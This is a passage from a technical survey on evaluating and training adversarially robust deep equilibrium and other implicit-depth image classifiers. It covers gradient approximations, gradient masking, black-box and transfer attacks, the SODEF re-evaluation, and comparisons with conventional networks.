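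Yang and colleagues print the second step with $B_n$ instead of its transpose. The two are equal only if $B_n$ is symmetric, so anyone who reimplements the attack should check this step.

In the earlier example with $f(z, x) = 0.5z + x$ and $x = 1$, Broyden's method visits the states 0, 1 and 2 and revises $B$ from $-1$ to $-2$. If the loss is the state itself and $\beta = 1$, then $v_0 = 1$ and $u_1 = 1$. The next step gives $v_1 = 0.5 + 1 - 1 = 0.5$ and $u_2 = 1 + 2 \cdot 0.5 = 2$, which is the exact gradient. $u_1$ is also the true derivative of the state after one step, since that state is $x$.

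If $B_n$ is accurate enough, $u_n$ converges to the exact solution, but the attack doesn't require this. Yang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for the strongest attack and chose 0.5 for a network with 8 forward steps and 0.05 for one with 50. They tested the estimates on each state of the 8-step network. The gradient from $u_{n+1}$ was always most effective against $z_n$, the state used to calculate it.

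### Unrolling from an intermediate state

The other method computes the unrolled gradient from an intermediate state $z_n$ instead of the solver's last state. As before, the attacker records the extra layer steps and backpropagates through them.

Against the third state of the 8-step network, the strongest unrolled attack started at the first state and recorded a single undamped step, while unrolling from the third state gave a weak attack. Yang and colleagues point out that such an attack computes its loss at the state after the recorded steps, so the gradient need not match the state where the unrolling began. Recording more steps from the first two states also weakened the attack, perhaps because the gradient estimates became less accurate.

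Both methods have an averaged version, which adds up the gradients from all the solver's states. PGD uses only the sign of the result, so dividing by the number of states makes no difference. The averaged gradient is a compromise between the directions that would increase the loss at each state separately.

Unrolling was usually stronger than the simultaneous adjoint, but on the early state of the 50/50 network it reduced accuracy only to 18.24%, while the simultaneous adjoint reduced it to 12.44%. Yang and colleagues also tried the adjoint Broyden method, which other researchers had developed to speed up training. When the attacks used gradients from the final state and the 8-step network classified images from its early state, accuracy was 45.29% with adjoint Broyden, 51.90% with unrolling and 54.90% with the simultaneous adjoint.

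### Reading out an early or an averaged state

The intermediate states can also be used for defence, because every state of a DEQ has the same shape and the classification layer can take any of them. The early-state defence stops the solver at a fixed earlier step. Since an altered input distorts the state again at every step, an earlier state should be less distorted. The averaged-state defence keeps a running sum of the states and classifies from their mean. Neither defence needs more memory than the plain network, and all three used 3.77 GB.

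The method for choosing the early state is a weak point. Yang and colleagues picked the step with the highest accuracy on held-out images under the ready-made attack. That attack targets the final state, so their method can favour a state because it is hard to attack using the final state's gradient. In the 50/50 network, they picked the state whose accuracy fell from 73.93% to 12.44%.

### Scoring a defence

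To score several defences fairly against many attacks, Yang and colleagues take each defence's lowest accuracy over all attacks, then report the defence for which this is highest. The table applies this rule to the DEQ with about 10 million parameters, trained with the unrolled gradient. Each pair of figures gives the percentage accuracy under 10-step PGD, then under AutoAttack. In the first column, "final", "intermediate" and "averaged" describe the gradient the attacker used.

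| Attacker's gradient | Final-state output | Early-state defence | Averaged-state defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.03 | 79.57 | 79.67 |
| Adjoint, final | 49.81 / 51.48 | 54.90 / 61.12 | 51.52 / 56.06 |
| Adjoint, intermediate | 59.49 / 61.95 | 39.19 / 55.47 | 52.43 / 58.69 |
| Adjoint, averaged | 54.91 / 52.95 | 42.76 / 56.84 | 49.47 / 55.02 |
| Unrolled, final | 42.67 / 37.27 | 51.90 / 56.86 | 49.02 / 50.45 |
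| Unrolled, intermediate | 62.24 / 65.53 | 29.38 / 25.41 | 55.10 / 58.63 |
| Unrolled, averaged | 51.52 / 49.66 | 34.20 / 49.74 | 47.12 / 48.37 |

The early-state defence has 51.90% accuracy when unrolled PGD attacks the final state. Taking the gradient from an intermediate state instead lowers this to 29.38% with PGD and 25.41% with AutoAttack. The defence therefore scores 25.41%, about half its accuracy under the first attack and 12 points below the undefended final state, which scores 37.27%. The averaged defence never falls below 47.12%, so it scores highest, and 47.12% becomes the network's robust accuracy.

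Taking the lowest figure for each defence is sound, since every successful attack shows a real failure. But comparing the defences is fair only if each was attacked equally well. Yang and colleagues chose the "intermediate" attack for the damage it did to the early-state defence, then used the same attack on the final-state and averaged-state defences without choosing an intermediate attack for either.

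The averaged defence has a further advantage, because the averaged gradient combines the gradients of several losses, one at each state, while the defended network has a single loss computed from the mean of the states. An attacker who knew the defence would differentiate that loss directly, through every step that contributes to the mean. None of the attacks in the table do this, so 47.12% is a rather loose upper bound.

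The rule also does not account for clean accuracy. On the normally trained DEQ described earlier, it selected the early state, which scored 1.31% against 0% for the other two but classified only 38.81% of clean images correctly.

### Why AutoAttack was sometimes weaker than PGD

AutoAttack is normally much stronger than ten steps of PGD, yet accuracy was higher under AutoAttack in 14 of the 18 pairs above. Yang and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate gradient estimates and to AutoAttack overfitting to the state that supplies the gradients, which makes its images less effective against a defence that uses another state.

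The second reason makes sense because APGD uses the measured loss to decide when to shorten its steps and where to restart. If it measures the loss at the wrong state, these adjustments help it fool that state instead of the defended one. When the gradient and the defended state matched well, AutoAttack was stronger by 5.4 points on the final state and 4.0 points on the early one.

The figures also suggest a fault in the set-up. Square alone left 45.34% accuracy on the final state of this network. AutoAttack includes Square, so a run on the final state could hardly leave more than about 45%, whatever gradient it received. Five of the six AutoAttack figures for the final state are higher, up to 65.53%. Those runs probably searched for images that fooled some other state, and Yang and colleagues then tested the images on the final one. An evaluator can supply any approximate gradient to AutoAttack,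 but the scores AutoAttack uses to judge success should come from the output that the deployed network uses.

### Searching 144 settings

In the later study, which also covered new ways of training DEQs, Yang and colleagues tried many ways of computing the gradient instead of choosing one. An unrolled attack has three settings: the state it starts from, the number of recorded steps and the damping factor. For each network, they ran 10-step PGD with all 8 starting states, 1 to 9 recorded steps and damping factors of 0.5 and 1, for a total of $8 \times 9 \times 2 = 144$ attacks. They reported the lowest accuracy from these attacks. The networks classified from the second-to-last state.

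The search made a modest difference. Across eight networks, accuracy under the best of the 144 attacks was 0.91 to 5.69 points lower than under ready-made PGD on the final state. The largest gap, from 54.91% to 49.22%, came from a network that combined both of the paper's new methods. The smallest came from the same combination trained with TRADES, a different form of adversarial training, so the size of the gap is hard to predict.

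With better gradients, AutoAttack became the stronger attack on all eight networks. On the network with the largest gap, it reduced accuracy further, from 49.22% to 43.79%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the search avoided the badly inaccurate gradients that had weakened AutoAttack.

The best settings also changed between the two studies. In the later one, a damping factor of 0.5 beat 1 at every starting state, and the best attack overall started at the third state and recorded five steps. The starting state made little difference, however. With damping of 0.5 and the best number of steps for each starting state, accuracy under PGD on the study's strongest network ranged from 55.18% to 55.68%.

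That agreement did not hold when Yang and colleagues ran APGD with cross-entropy on seven of the best settings for the same network.

| Starting state, recorded steps | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 55.18 | 53.29 |
| 3, 4 | 55.36 | 56.75 |
| 3, 6 | 55.24 | 56.95 |
| 3, 7 | 55.35 | 57.07 |
| 4, 5 | 55.24 | 53.38 |
| 5, 5 | 55.53 | 53.92 |
| 6, 5 | 55.59 | 53.91 |

The seven settings are within half a point of one another under PGD. Under APGD, the four settings with five recorded steps are about three points stronger than the other three, possibly because training also used five unrolled steps. The other 137 settings were never run with APGD, so selecting by PGD ranking may have left out a stronger one.

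### What to run and what it costs

An evaluator of a DEQ can build on this as follows:

1. Establish which state, or which mixture of states, the deployed network classifies from. Score every attacked image on that output.
2. On about 1,000 test images, run PGD with all 144 unrolled settings, and with the simultaneous adjoint at each solver step.
3. Choose several of the best settings, with different numbers of recorded steps, and give each to AutoAttack on the full test set.
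4. Run a separate attack that backpropagates through the whole solve.
5. Count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it.

The last step costs nothing extra. Both studies report the accuracy under the single most successful attack, and the combined figure is usually lower.

The search takes about a day on one graphics card. Yang and colleagues measured 5.4 seconds per batch for 10-step PGD with the unrolled gradient, and 6.5 seconds with the simultaneous adjoint, on an NVIDIA 3090. If a batch has 96 images, as in their training runs, one unrolled setting takes about 9 minutes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. All 144 take about 22 hours, or less than two and a half hours on 1,000 images. 100-step APGD takes ten times as long as 10-step PGD, or about an hour and a half per setting on the full test set.

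### What approximate gradients can miss

The unrolled gradient treats its starting state $z_n$ as a constant, so it omits the image's effect on the state in earlier steps. In the two-number example at the start, an attacker who takes the converged state $(1, 2)$ and records one undamped step gets $p = x$ and $q = 2$, so the score is $x - 2$ and its derivative is $+1$. The true derivative is $-1$. With two recorded steps, $q$ becomes $2x$ and the sign is right. A real layer may need more steps, and the evaluator can't know how many without trying. The simultaneous adjoint accounts for the state's dependence on the image, but it relies on Broyden's approximate inverse and on a formula that assumes a fixed point, so its gradient is an estimate when the state has not converged.

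*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) notes that earlier evaluations of DEQs relied on approximate gradients, which raises concerns about gradient masking. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) still cites Yang and colleagues' first study for the correct way to attack a DEQ.

One defence in their later study is harder to assess. While the solver runs, it repeatedly adjusts the input image to make the network's prediction more confident. The unrolled attack does not differentiate through these adjustments. The defence kept 55.19% accuracy on adversarial images made against the same network without the adjustments and 55.18% on those made against the full defence, so the attack seems to have gained nothing from including them. Yang and colleagues considered a special approximation of this step unnecessary because the adjustments happen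 only in the forward pass. An attack that differentiates through the adjustments would settle whether they were right.

Backpropagating through the whole solve avoids these approximations, but the usual objection is that it needs too much memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) removes most of that memory use with checkpointing. The attack runs the defence forward and saves each state, but not the calculations that produced it. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time from its saved state and multiplying the derivatives together.

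They tested the method on defences that clean an image with a diffusion model. For one of them, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the original paper reported an accuracy of 70.64% under an attack with adjoint gradients. Accuracy was 45.69% under their attack with the full gradient, or 42.75% when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 cleaned copies of each image. Other details of the attacks differed too, so the gradient may not account for the whole drop. The same technique should work on a DEQ with 8 solver steps, which is a much shorter computation, if the backward pass also covers the updates to Broyden's matrix.

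Attacks need enough steps as well as good gradients. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacked defences that clean the screenshots an AI agent reads, using exact gradients through every cleaning step. On a sample of only 20 pages, extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart reduced one defence's accuracy by a further 15 points and another's by 2.5. By comparison, the PGD attacks in the 144-setting search had 10 steps.

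The full gradient does not always give the strongest attack, however. In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier that first runs an optimiser to fit a small neural network to each image, then classifies the fitted parameters. Like a DEQ, it has an iterative solver between the input and the output. They attacked it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, with changes of up to 32/256 per pixel. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 89.1%.

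| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Implicit gradient, which assumes the optimiser has converged | 69.0 |
| Backpropagation through the whole optimisation | 48.0 |
| Backpropagation through a few steps, starting near the solution | 37.0 |
| Backpropagation in short segments along the whole run | 34.1 |
| AutoAttack | 5.0 |

Shor and colleagues attribute the weakness of the implicit gradient to the optimiser's limited number of steps, since it rarely reaches the exact solution that the formula assumes. They attribute the weakness of full backpropagation to gradients that vanish over many steps. Shortening the backpropagation chain helped, but their best gradient attack still left 34.1% accuracy, compared with 5% under AutoAttack, which does not depend on gradients alone.

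## Testing with transferred and query-based attacks

Even a correct gradient can be a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples, so an evaluator also needs attacks that don't use the defended model's gradients. Query-based attacks submit altered images to the model and use only its outputs to guide the search. Transfer attacks create the images using a different model, called the surrogate, and test them on the defended one. If either kind of attack succeeds, the defended model is not robust on that image. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because these attacks are usually weaker than a gradient attack that has good gradients.

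### Searching with scores: Square and SPSA

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, replaced the gradient with random search. For the usual per-pixel bound, each step works as follows:

1. Pick a square patch of the image at random.
2. In each colour channel, move the whole patch to the top or the bottom of its permitted range.
3. Query the model, and keep the change only if it lowers the score of the right class relative to the highest wrong score.
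4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

Square keeps the perturbation at or near the edge of the permitted range in every query. On ImageNet networks, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind.

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates a gradient from scores instead. The attacker draws $m$ random vectors $v_j$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, and measures the loss a small distance $\delta$ either side of the image along each one:

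$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{L(x+\delta v_j)-L(x-\delta v_j)}{2\delta}\,v_j.$$

Suppose an image has two pixel values and the loss is $3x_1 - x_2$. The probe $(1, 1)$ gives the estimate $(2, 2)$, and the probe $(1, -1)$ gives $(4, -4)$. Their average is the true gradient, $(3, -1)$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the estimate is noisy unless the number of probes $m$ is large, and each probe takes two queries.

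Both attacks have already exposed masking in implicit-depth networks, Square in the non-converged DEQ and SPSA in SOBlock.

Neither is immune to a flat loss, however. In the earlier one-number neural ODE $dz/dt = z - z^3$, suppose the clean start is 0.1, the attacker can shift it by up to 0.11, and $T = 12$. In single-precision arithmetic, every start between about 0.03 and 1 ends at exactly 1. SPSA with $\delta = 0.01$ therefore gets the same output for 0.09 and 0.11, and its gradient estimate is zero. With $\delta = 0.11$ it compares 0.21 with $-0.01$, which end at $+1$ and $-1$, so the estimate has the correct sign. A Square-style search, which always moves by the full budget, would succeed as soon as it tried the downward move. An evaluator should therefore vary both the size and the number of probes before drawing conclusions from a failed SPSA run.

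Square can also fail because it ran too briefly. For the defence by Xiao and colleagues in the earlier AutoAttack table, one run of Square within AutoAttack brought the combined figure to 18.50%. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) restarted Square 30 times in *RobustBench*, the figure fell to 7.40%.

### Searching with labels alone: RayS

Some defences distort the network's scores. Croce and colleagues re-tested one that adjusts each image before classification to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts. The adjustment hardly ever changes the decision, so it can't add real robustness. But it makes the network extremely confident almost everywhere, which causes numerical problems for both PGD and Square.

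*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) uses only the predicted label, not the scores. The attack picks a direction, with a plus or minus sign for every pixel value, and finds by binary search how far the image must move along it before the label changes. It then flips the signs in a block of pixels. If the label doesn't change at the shortest distance so far, the attack discards the new direction after that one query. Otherwise it searches for a shorter distance. The blocks shrink as the search proceeds, and the attack succeeds if the shortest distance is within the bound. On several defences that claimed state-of-the-art results, robust accuracy was up to 28% lower under RayS than under PGD.

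The confidence-raising defence had a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%. RayS, an attack that ignores confidence, reduced this to 66.6% with 10,000 queries. The network without the defence had the same accuracy under this attack.

The same case shows how badly a label-only attack can perform. The defence's designers had run attacks of this type and measured 86.0% robust accuracy for both versions, against 88.0% accuracy on clean images. Croce and colleagues suspect that the attacks were used incorrectly or run for too few iterations. The error could have been detected at the time, because gradient attacks can properly test the undefended network, which is conventional, and APGD reduces its accuracy to 63.7%. An evaluator can catch this kind of error by first running any query-based attack on a conventional network of known robustness. Even the good RayS run overestimated robust accuracy by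 about three points here, and the *RobustBench* paper notes that RayS tends to do so in general.

Yang and colleagues' DEQ defence, which also adjusts the image to raise confidence while the solver runs, would be a natural target for RayS.

### Attacking through a surrogate

A transfer attack needs a surrogate that has usable gradients and makes mistakes similar to the defended model's. When a defence adds a component to an existing network, the obvious surrogate is the same network without it. For SODEF, this is the feature extractor with its original classifier and no ODE layer.

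The underlying network isn't always the best surrogate for attacking a defence. For one defence that Croce and colleagues re-tested, adversarial images made on the underlying network transferred less well than images made on an unrelated, adversarially trained network. The underlying network also had masked gradients. Its accuracy was 65.40% under a weaker attack but 7.7% under APGD.

A failed transfer attack can also be very misleading. Another defence cleans each image using a network trained to detect adversarial inputs. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it kept 62.0% accuracy on adversarial images transferred from the underlying network, but 29.1% under a direct attack and 25.0% under a longer one.

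To craft transferred attacks on a DEQ, an evaluator could use an adversarially trained conventional network as the surrogate, or a copy of the DEQ that takes a fixed number of damped steps and allows ordinary backpropagation. A separate surrogate is needed because removing the solver from a DEQ does not leave a simpler network to attack. The copy is likely to be the better surrogate if its predictions agree with the original's on most images.

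### The re-evaluation of SODEF

Kang and colleagues built their most credible version of SODEF on a network that others had trained with TRADES. They froze the feature extractor's weights and trained an ODE layer on top with integration time $T = 5$. This version raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76%.

Kang and colleagues also ran a transfer test, and report in their code repository that SODEF kept 61.94% accuracy on images that AutoAttack had made against the TRADES network. Attacking SODEF directly lowered accuracy further, to 57.76%, which looked like evidence against gradient masking.

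Croce and colleagues found the flaw in how AutoAttack returns its results. AutoAttack returns an image unchanged if it finds no adversarial example for it or if the network already misclassifies it. This is harmless when the evaluator tests the same network again, but it means most of the "adversarial" images in a transfer test are clean.

In Kang and colleagues' results, the TRADES network classified 85.48% of clean images correctly and 53.69% under attack, so AutoAttack altered about 32% of the images and returned the other 68% unchanged. SODEF misclassified 14.82% of clean images. Even if every altered image had fooled SODEF, the unaltered ones would have given it an accuracy of at least 53.4%, almost exactly the TRADES network's score under attack.

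The second transfer test of SODEF, on a larger network from RobustBench, was less informative. That network scored 92.23% on clean images and 66.58% under AutoAttack, so the attack altered only about 26% of the images. SODEF's clean accuracy was 93.73%, so it would have scored at least 68.1% even if it had misclassified every altered image. It was therefore certain to score higher than the original network, and its reported score was 73.38%.

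AutoAttack's successful images are also poorly suited to transfer, because the attack isn't designed to increase the model's confidence in the wrong class once it has found an error. A slightly different model may still classify such an image correctly.

Croce and colleagues used the same surrogate, a TRADES network, with a different attack. They ran APGD for 100 steps on every clean image with the cross-entropy, margin and targeted DLR losses, and kept the highest-loss version from each run whether or not it fooled the surrogate. They counted the attack on an image as successful if any of these versions fooled SODEF. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent on 1,000 test images.

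| Bound | TRADES network, AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack images | SODEF, transferred APGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| 0.5 Euclidean length | 59.1 | 66.8 | 58.2 |

The middle column is close to Kang and colleagues' 61.94%, so the re-evaluation had reproduced their set-up. Changing only the method of making the images removed the whole advantage. The new images also reduced accuracy more than Square, which had left it at 62.21% on this model. Square had revealed the masking by outperforming the gradient attacks, but it greatly underestimated the extent of the masking.

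It makes sense that transfer succeeds, because SODEF and the TRADES network compute the same features. An image whose features have moved into another class's region therefore starts the ODE in the wrong place. If a stable equilibrium for the wrong class lies nearby, the state converges to it during integration.

### How far the result goes

With only 1,000 images, an accuracy near 52% has a sampling error of about three points either way. SODEF correctly classified 17 fewer images than the TRADES network at one bound and 9 fewer at the other, which is weak evidence that the ODE layer made the network less robust. The evidence that the layer added no robustness is much stronger, because SODEF's claimed gain was over four points at the first bound and over eight at the second.

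An appendix adds a second test, on the larger network, in which transferred APGD images reduced SODEF's accuracy from the reported 71.28% to 65.02%. Accuracy fell to 64.20% when an image counted as robust only if it was classified correctly under both this attack and AutoAttack, compared with 66.56% for the network without SODEF. Combining attacks would probably lower the 52.2% a little too.

Both tests used CIFAR-10 and adversarially trained feature extractors. Croce and colleagues did not retest the versions of SODEF built on normally trained networks, whose much larger gains already showed signs of masking. A proper transfer test of those versions would need a surrogate built from the trained feature extractor, perhaps with a linear classifier fitted on top.

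### Eight other defences

SODEF was the only implicit-depth network among the nine defences in the study. The others run an optimiser or another iterative procedure on each image. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with a perturbation bound of 2/255 in the second row and 8/255 in the others. The last column gives the running time relative to the underlying network.

| What the defence does to each image | Reported | Re-tested | Underlying network | Time |
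|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its features through a stable ODE (SODEF) | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects the hidden activations | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Moves it towards what a detector calls clean | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
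| Cleans it with a separately trained detector | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Cleans it by comparing it with other images | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

(The 34.5% in the second row is what Croce and colleagues measured when they repeated the original attack on their own copy of the defence. The original paper claimed 50%.)

Five of the nine underlying networks were already adversarially trained, and the defence made none of them more robust. The noise-removal defence improved a normally trained network from 0% to 33.7%, but plain adversarial training does much better in a fraction of the running time.

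AutoAttack's default of returning clean images had misled other researchers too. For the third defence in the table, it made AutoAttack look weaker than PGD, and for the eighth it gave 67.79%, compared with 63.83% from a simpler attack. The same default may help explain why AutoAttack was often weaker than PGD in Yang and colleagues' tests of DEQs, where the gradients did not always come from the state under test.

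Several of the successful attacks resemble the DEQ attacks on intermediate states. For the defence that corrects hidden activations, the designers had argued that differentiating through the optimisation was too difficult. Croce and colleagues held the optimised corrections fixed and differentiated only the final forward pass, much as the unrolled gradient treats its starting state as a constant. With the same PGD attack, this cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD lowered it to 5.6%. For the defence that fell to 3.7%, they averaged gradients over the intermediate images. For the noise-removal defence, they dropped the approximation and backpropagated through the whole procedure, averaging over 200 random runs per step.

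### The recommended order of tests

Croce and colleagues turned this experience into six steps, which extend the advice that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019:

1. Transfer attacks that work against the underlying network, and consider other surrogates, such as models from RobustBench. Transfer the high-loss image even when the attack on the surrogate failed.
2. Use several black-box attacks, such as Square and RayS, to check that the defence is more robust than the underlying network.
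3. Attack the full defence with strong white-box attacks where possible. APGD with several losses and restarts was reliable in most cases.
4. If gradient attacks fail because a step is non-differentiable or the gradient vanishes, combine APGD with BPDA and try different approximations of the backward pass, including ones that use the intermediate states.
5. If the defence is random, average over the randomness or fix the random seed at each attack step.
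6. Always try to build an adaptive attack for the particular defence. It should be stronger than the non-adaptive attacks, and if it isn't, something is wrong with it.

The tests that need little compute come early. Testing transferred images takes only a forward pass through the defence, which matters when that pass is slow. For implicit-depth networks, the fourth step requires most of the work because it covers the choice of unrolled steps, solver and output state.

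### RobustBench's rule and its one exception

RobustBench excludes models that optimise during inference, as well as those with zero gradients or random outputs. The *RobustBench* paper explains that an optimisation loop makes backpropagation very difficult or extremely compute-intensive, so evaluators usually have to design an attack with hand-made losses for each defence. Such attacks are hard to standardise, and the maintainers preferred a reliable leaderboard to an open one. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift them if reliable standard tests appear.

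The RobustBench documentation still states the rule, and Croce and colleagues count implicit layers as optimisation during inference, yet SODEF is on the leaderboard. This may be because the rule's wording doesn't cover ODE solvers, which integrate an equation and don't minimise anything.

The larger SODEF model is the only implicit-depth network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table at 8/255, where it ranks 16th of 99. Its robust accuracy is listed as 71.28% under AutoAttack, but its rank is based on the best known figure, 64.20%. The same network without the ODE layer ranks 11th. In a copy of the table on Nicholas Carlini's website, only SODEF and the defence by Xiao and colleagues are flagged as having potentially unreliable AutoAttack results. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table has no implicit-depth networks among its 38 entries.

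Large gaps between the two figures are rare, but they occur even among the top-ranked models. The model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, falls to 73.10% under APGD with BPDA and ranks second.

### Passing the checklist

Researchers often treat the five symptoms of obfuscated gradients as a test that a defence can pass. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for example, checks for three of them, finds none and concludes that its defence does not rely on obfuscation.

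*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that passing the checklist does not rule out gradient obfuscation. It studies defences that inject random noise into the network and gives a counterexample in which the checklist fails to detect that obfuscated gradients are the main source of the apparent robustness.

Several symptoms of gradient masking are identified by comparing two attacks, and the comparison is only as reliable as the weaker attack. In SODEF's transfer test, direct AutoAttack beat transferred AutoAttack by about four points, the expected result when gradients are not masked, but only because most of the transferred images were clean. An evaluator who reports that white-box attacks beat black-box attacks should also report how strong the black-box attacks were on a conventional network.

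*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that such checks mostly give yes-or-no answers and ignore the degree of masking, and it proposes several numerical measures that take little compute. The degree matters especially for DEQs, because masking in the converged ones was often partial.

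## Training a robust equilibrium model and comparing it fairly

*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* reports that a DEQ trained only on clean images has almost no robustness, so researchers usually combine these networks with adversarial training. Adversarial training runs the attack during training, so a solver that fails to converge also weakens the adversarial images that the network learns from. Adversarial training also works on conventional networks, so a DEQ shows an advantage only if it beats a conventional network of similar size that was trained equally well.

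### Adversarial training with a solver in the loop

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. For each batch, Yang and colleagues run ten PGD steps of size 2/255 within a bound of 8/255, then update the weights on the resulting images. Each PGD step, like the weight update, needs a forward solve for the hidden state and a backward computation for the gradient. With 8 forward and 7 backward solver steps, an ordinary weight update takes 15 solver steps. An adversarial update takes $11 \times 15 = 165$, because it includes the ten PGD steps as well.

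In their later study, Yang and colleagues first trained a truncated version of the network on clean images for 16,000 updates, to give the solver a good starting point. They then switched to adversarial images, for a total of 210 passes through the data. At their measured speed of 30.2 images per second, the adversarial part takes about three and a half days on one graphics card.

Adversarial training with PGD was also unstable when the Jacobian penalty had a weight of 0.4, as in the first study, and raising the weight to 2.0 improved the results. Under TRADES, the two weights gave almost the same results. Yang and colleagues suspect that TRADES itself has a stabilising effect.

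They had less success with the standard techniques for training robust conventional networks. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, made the loss numerically undefined after about 20 passes through the data, so they trained their DEQs without it and used a different optimiser from the usual one. The conventional networks in the comparisons below come from a 2021 study by Pang and colleagues that tuned such details carefully, so the DEQs are at a disadvantage that may have little to do with their being equilibrium models.

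### Solving for the fixed point and the attack together

A plain PGD attack solves for the equilibrium almost exactly, moves the image a little, discards the gradient calculation and starts again. Gurumurthy and colleagues, in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*, avoid this waste by updating the hidden state $z$, the gradient vector $u$ and the perturbation $\delta$ together:

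$$
\begin{aligned}
z &\leftarrow f(z, x + \delta),\\
u &\leftarrow \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} u + \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top},\\
\delta &\leftarrow P\!\left(\delta + \alpha \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} u\right).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $P$ pulls the perturbation back inside the bound. The first two lines each take one step of the usual forward and backward solves. If all three quantities stop changing, $z$ is a fixed point for the altered image, $u$ gives the exact gradient there, and the attack cannot progress further along that gradient.

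Take $f(z, x) = 0.5z + x$ with $x = 1$, let the loss be $z$, and let the attacker change $x$ by up to 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and everything starting at zero, the updates go as follows.

| Iteration | $z$ | $u$ | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.875 | 0.10 |

The perturbation reaches its limit at the third iteration, while $z$ is still well short of its final value of 2.2. The vector $u$ hasn't reached its final value of 2 either, but it already has the right sign.

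Training also saves a solve by reusing the $u$ from the end of the attack. The attack raises the same loss that training lowers, so this $u$ gives the gradient for the weights, $u^\top \partial f/\partial \theta$.

On one MNIST image, 80 joint iterations took 1.4 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 9 to 10 hours instead of 20 to 21 on the same three graphics cards, and used almost the same amount of memory. Gurumurthy and colleagues trained a small DEQ for 20 passes through the data, limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

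| Training images | Bound | Clean | PGD | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 78.47 | 2.38 | 3.71 |
| PGD | 1 | 54.91 | 37.40 | 36.17 |
| Joint attack | 1 | 55.54 | 37.31 | 37.77 |
| PGD | 0.5 | 68.48 | 51.77 | 50.14 |
| Joint attack | 0.5 | 67.79 | 51.39 | 51.25 |

The joint method therefore halves the training time without measurably reducing robustness, at least against these two attacks. Both attacks depend on the gradient at the final state, and Gurumurthy and colleagues did not run Square, AutoAttack or an attack on intermediate states. The robust accuracies are also low for this bound. Bunzel reports a mean robust accuracy of 76.36% for the 20 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench with a Euclidean bound of 0.5, though most of those networks are probably much larger.

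The three coupled updates are harder to solve than the equilibrium alone, often taking 50 to 100 iterations where an ordinary DEQ takes 10 to 20. Gurumurthy and colleagues warn that stopping early would greatly reduce robustness. For each image, the researchers keep the iterate with the highest loss. Its hidden state may not have converged, so an evaluator who uses this method should solve for the equilibrium again on the chosen image and score that result.

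Yang and colleagues adopted the idea of updating $u$ alongside $z$ in their simultaneous adjoint. They did not update the image in the same solve, because coupling the three updates makes convergence harder, and they generated their training images with ordinary PGD.

### DEQs and conventional networks of equal size

Yang and colleagues compared two adversarially trained DEQs with two conventional networks. DEQ-Large, the 10-million-parameter model attacked in earlier sections, has about as many parameters as ResNet-18. DEQ-XL, with 48 million, is similar in size to WRN-34-10, a wide residual network. Both DEQs were trained with the unrolled gradient and classify from the average of their solver states. The robust accuracy given for each DEQ is its lowest under any attack gradient in the study. All accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

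| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| DEQ-Large | 10 million | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 |
| WRN-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| DEQ-XL | 48 million | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 |

Under PGD, the DEQs score 6.5 and 4.9 points lower than the conventional networks. Under AutoAttack, DEQ-Large matches ResNet-18, and DEQ-XL scores 1.9 points higher than its conventional counterpart. Yang and colleagues described the DEQs as competitive with, or slightly more robust than, the conventional networks, which fits only the AutoAttack results.

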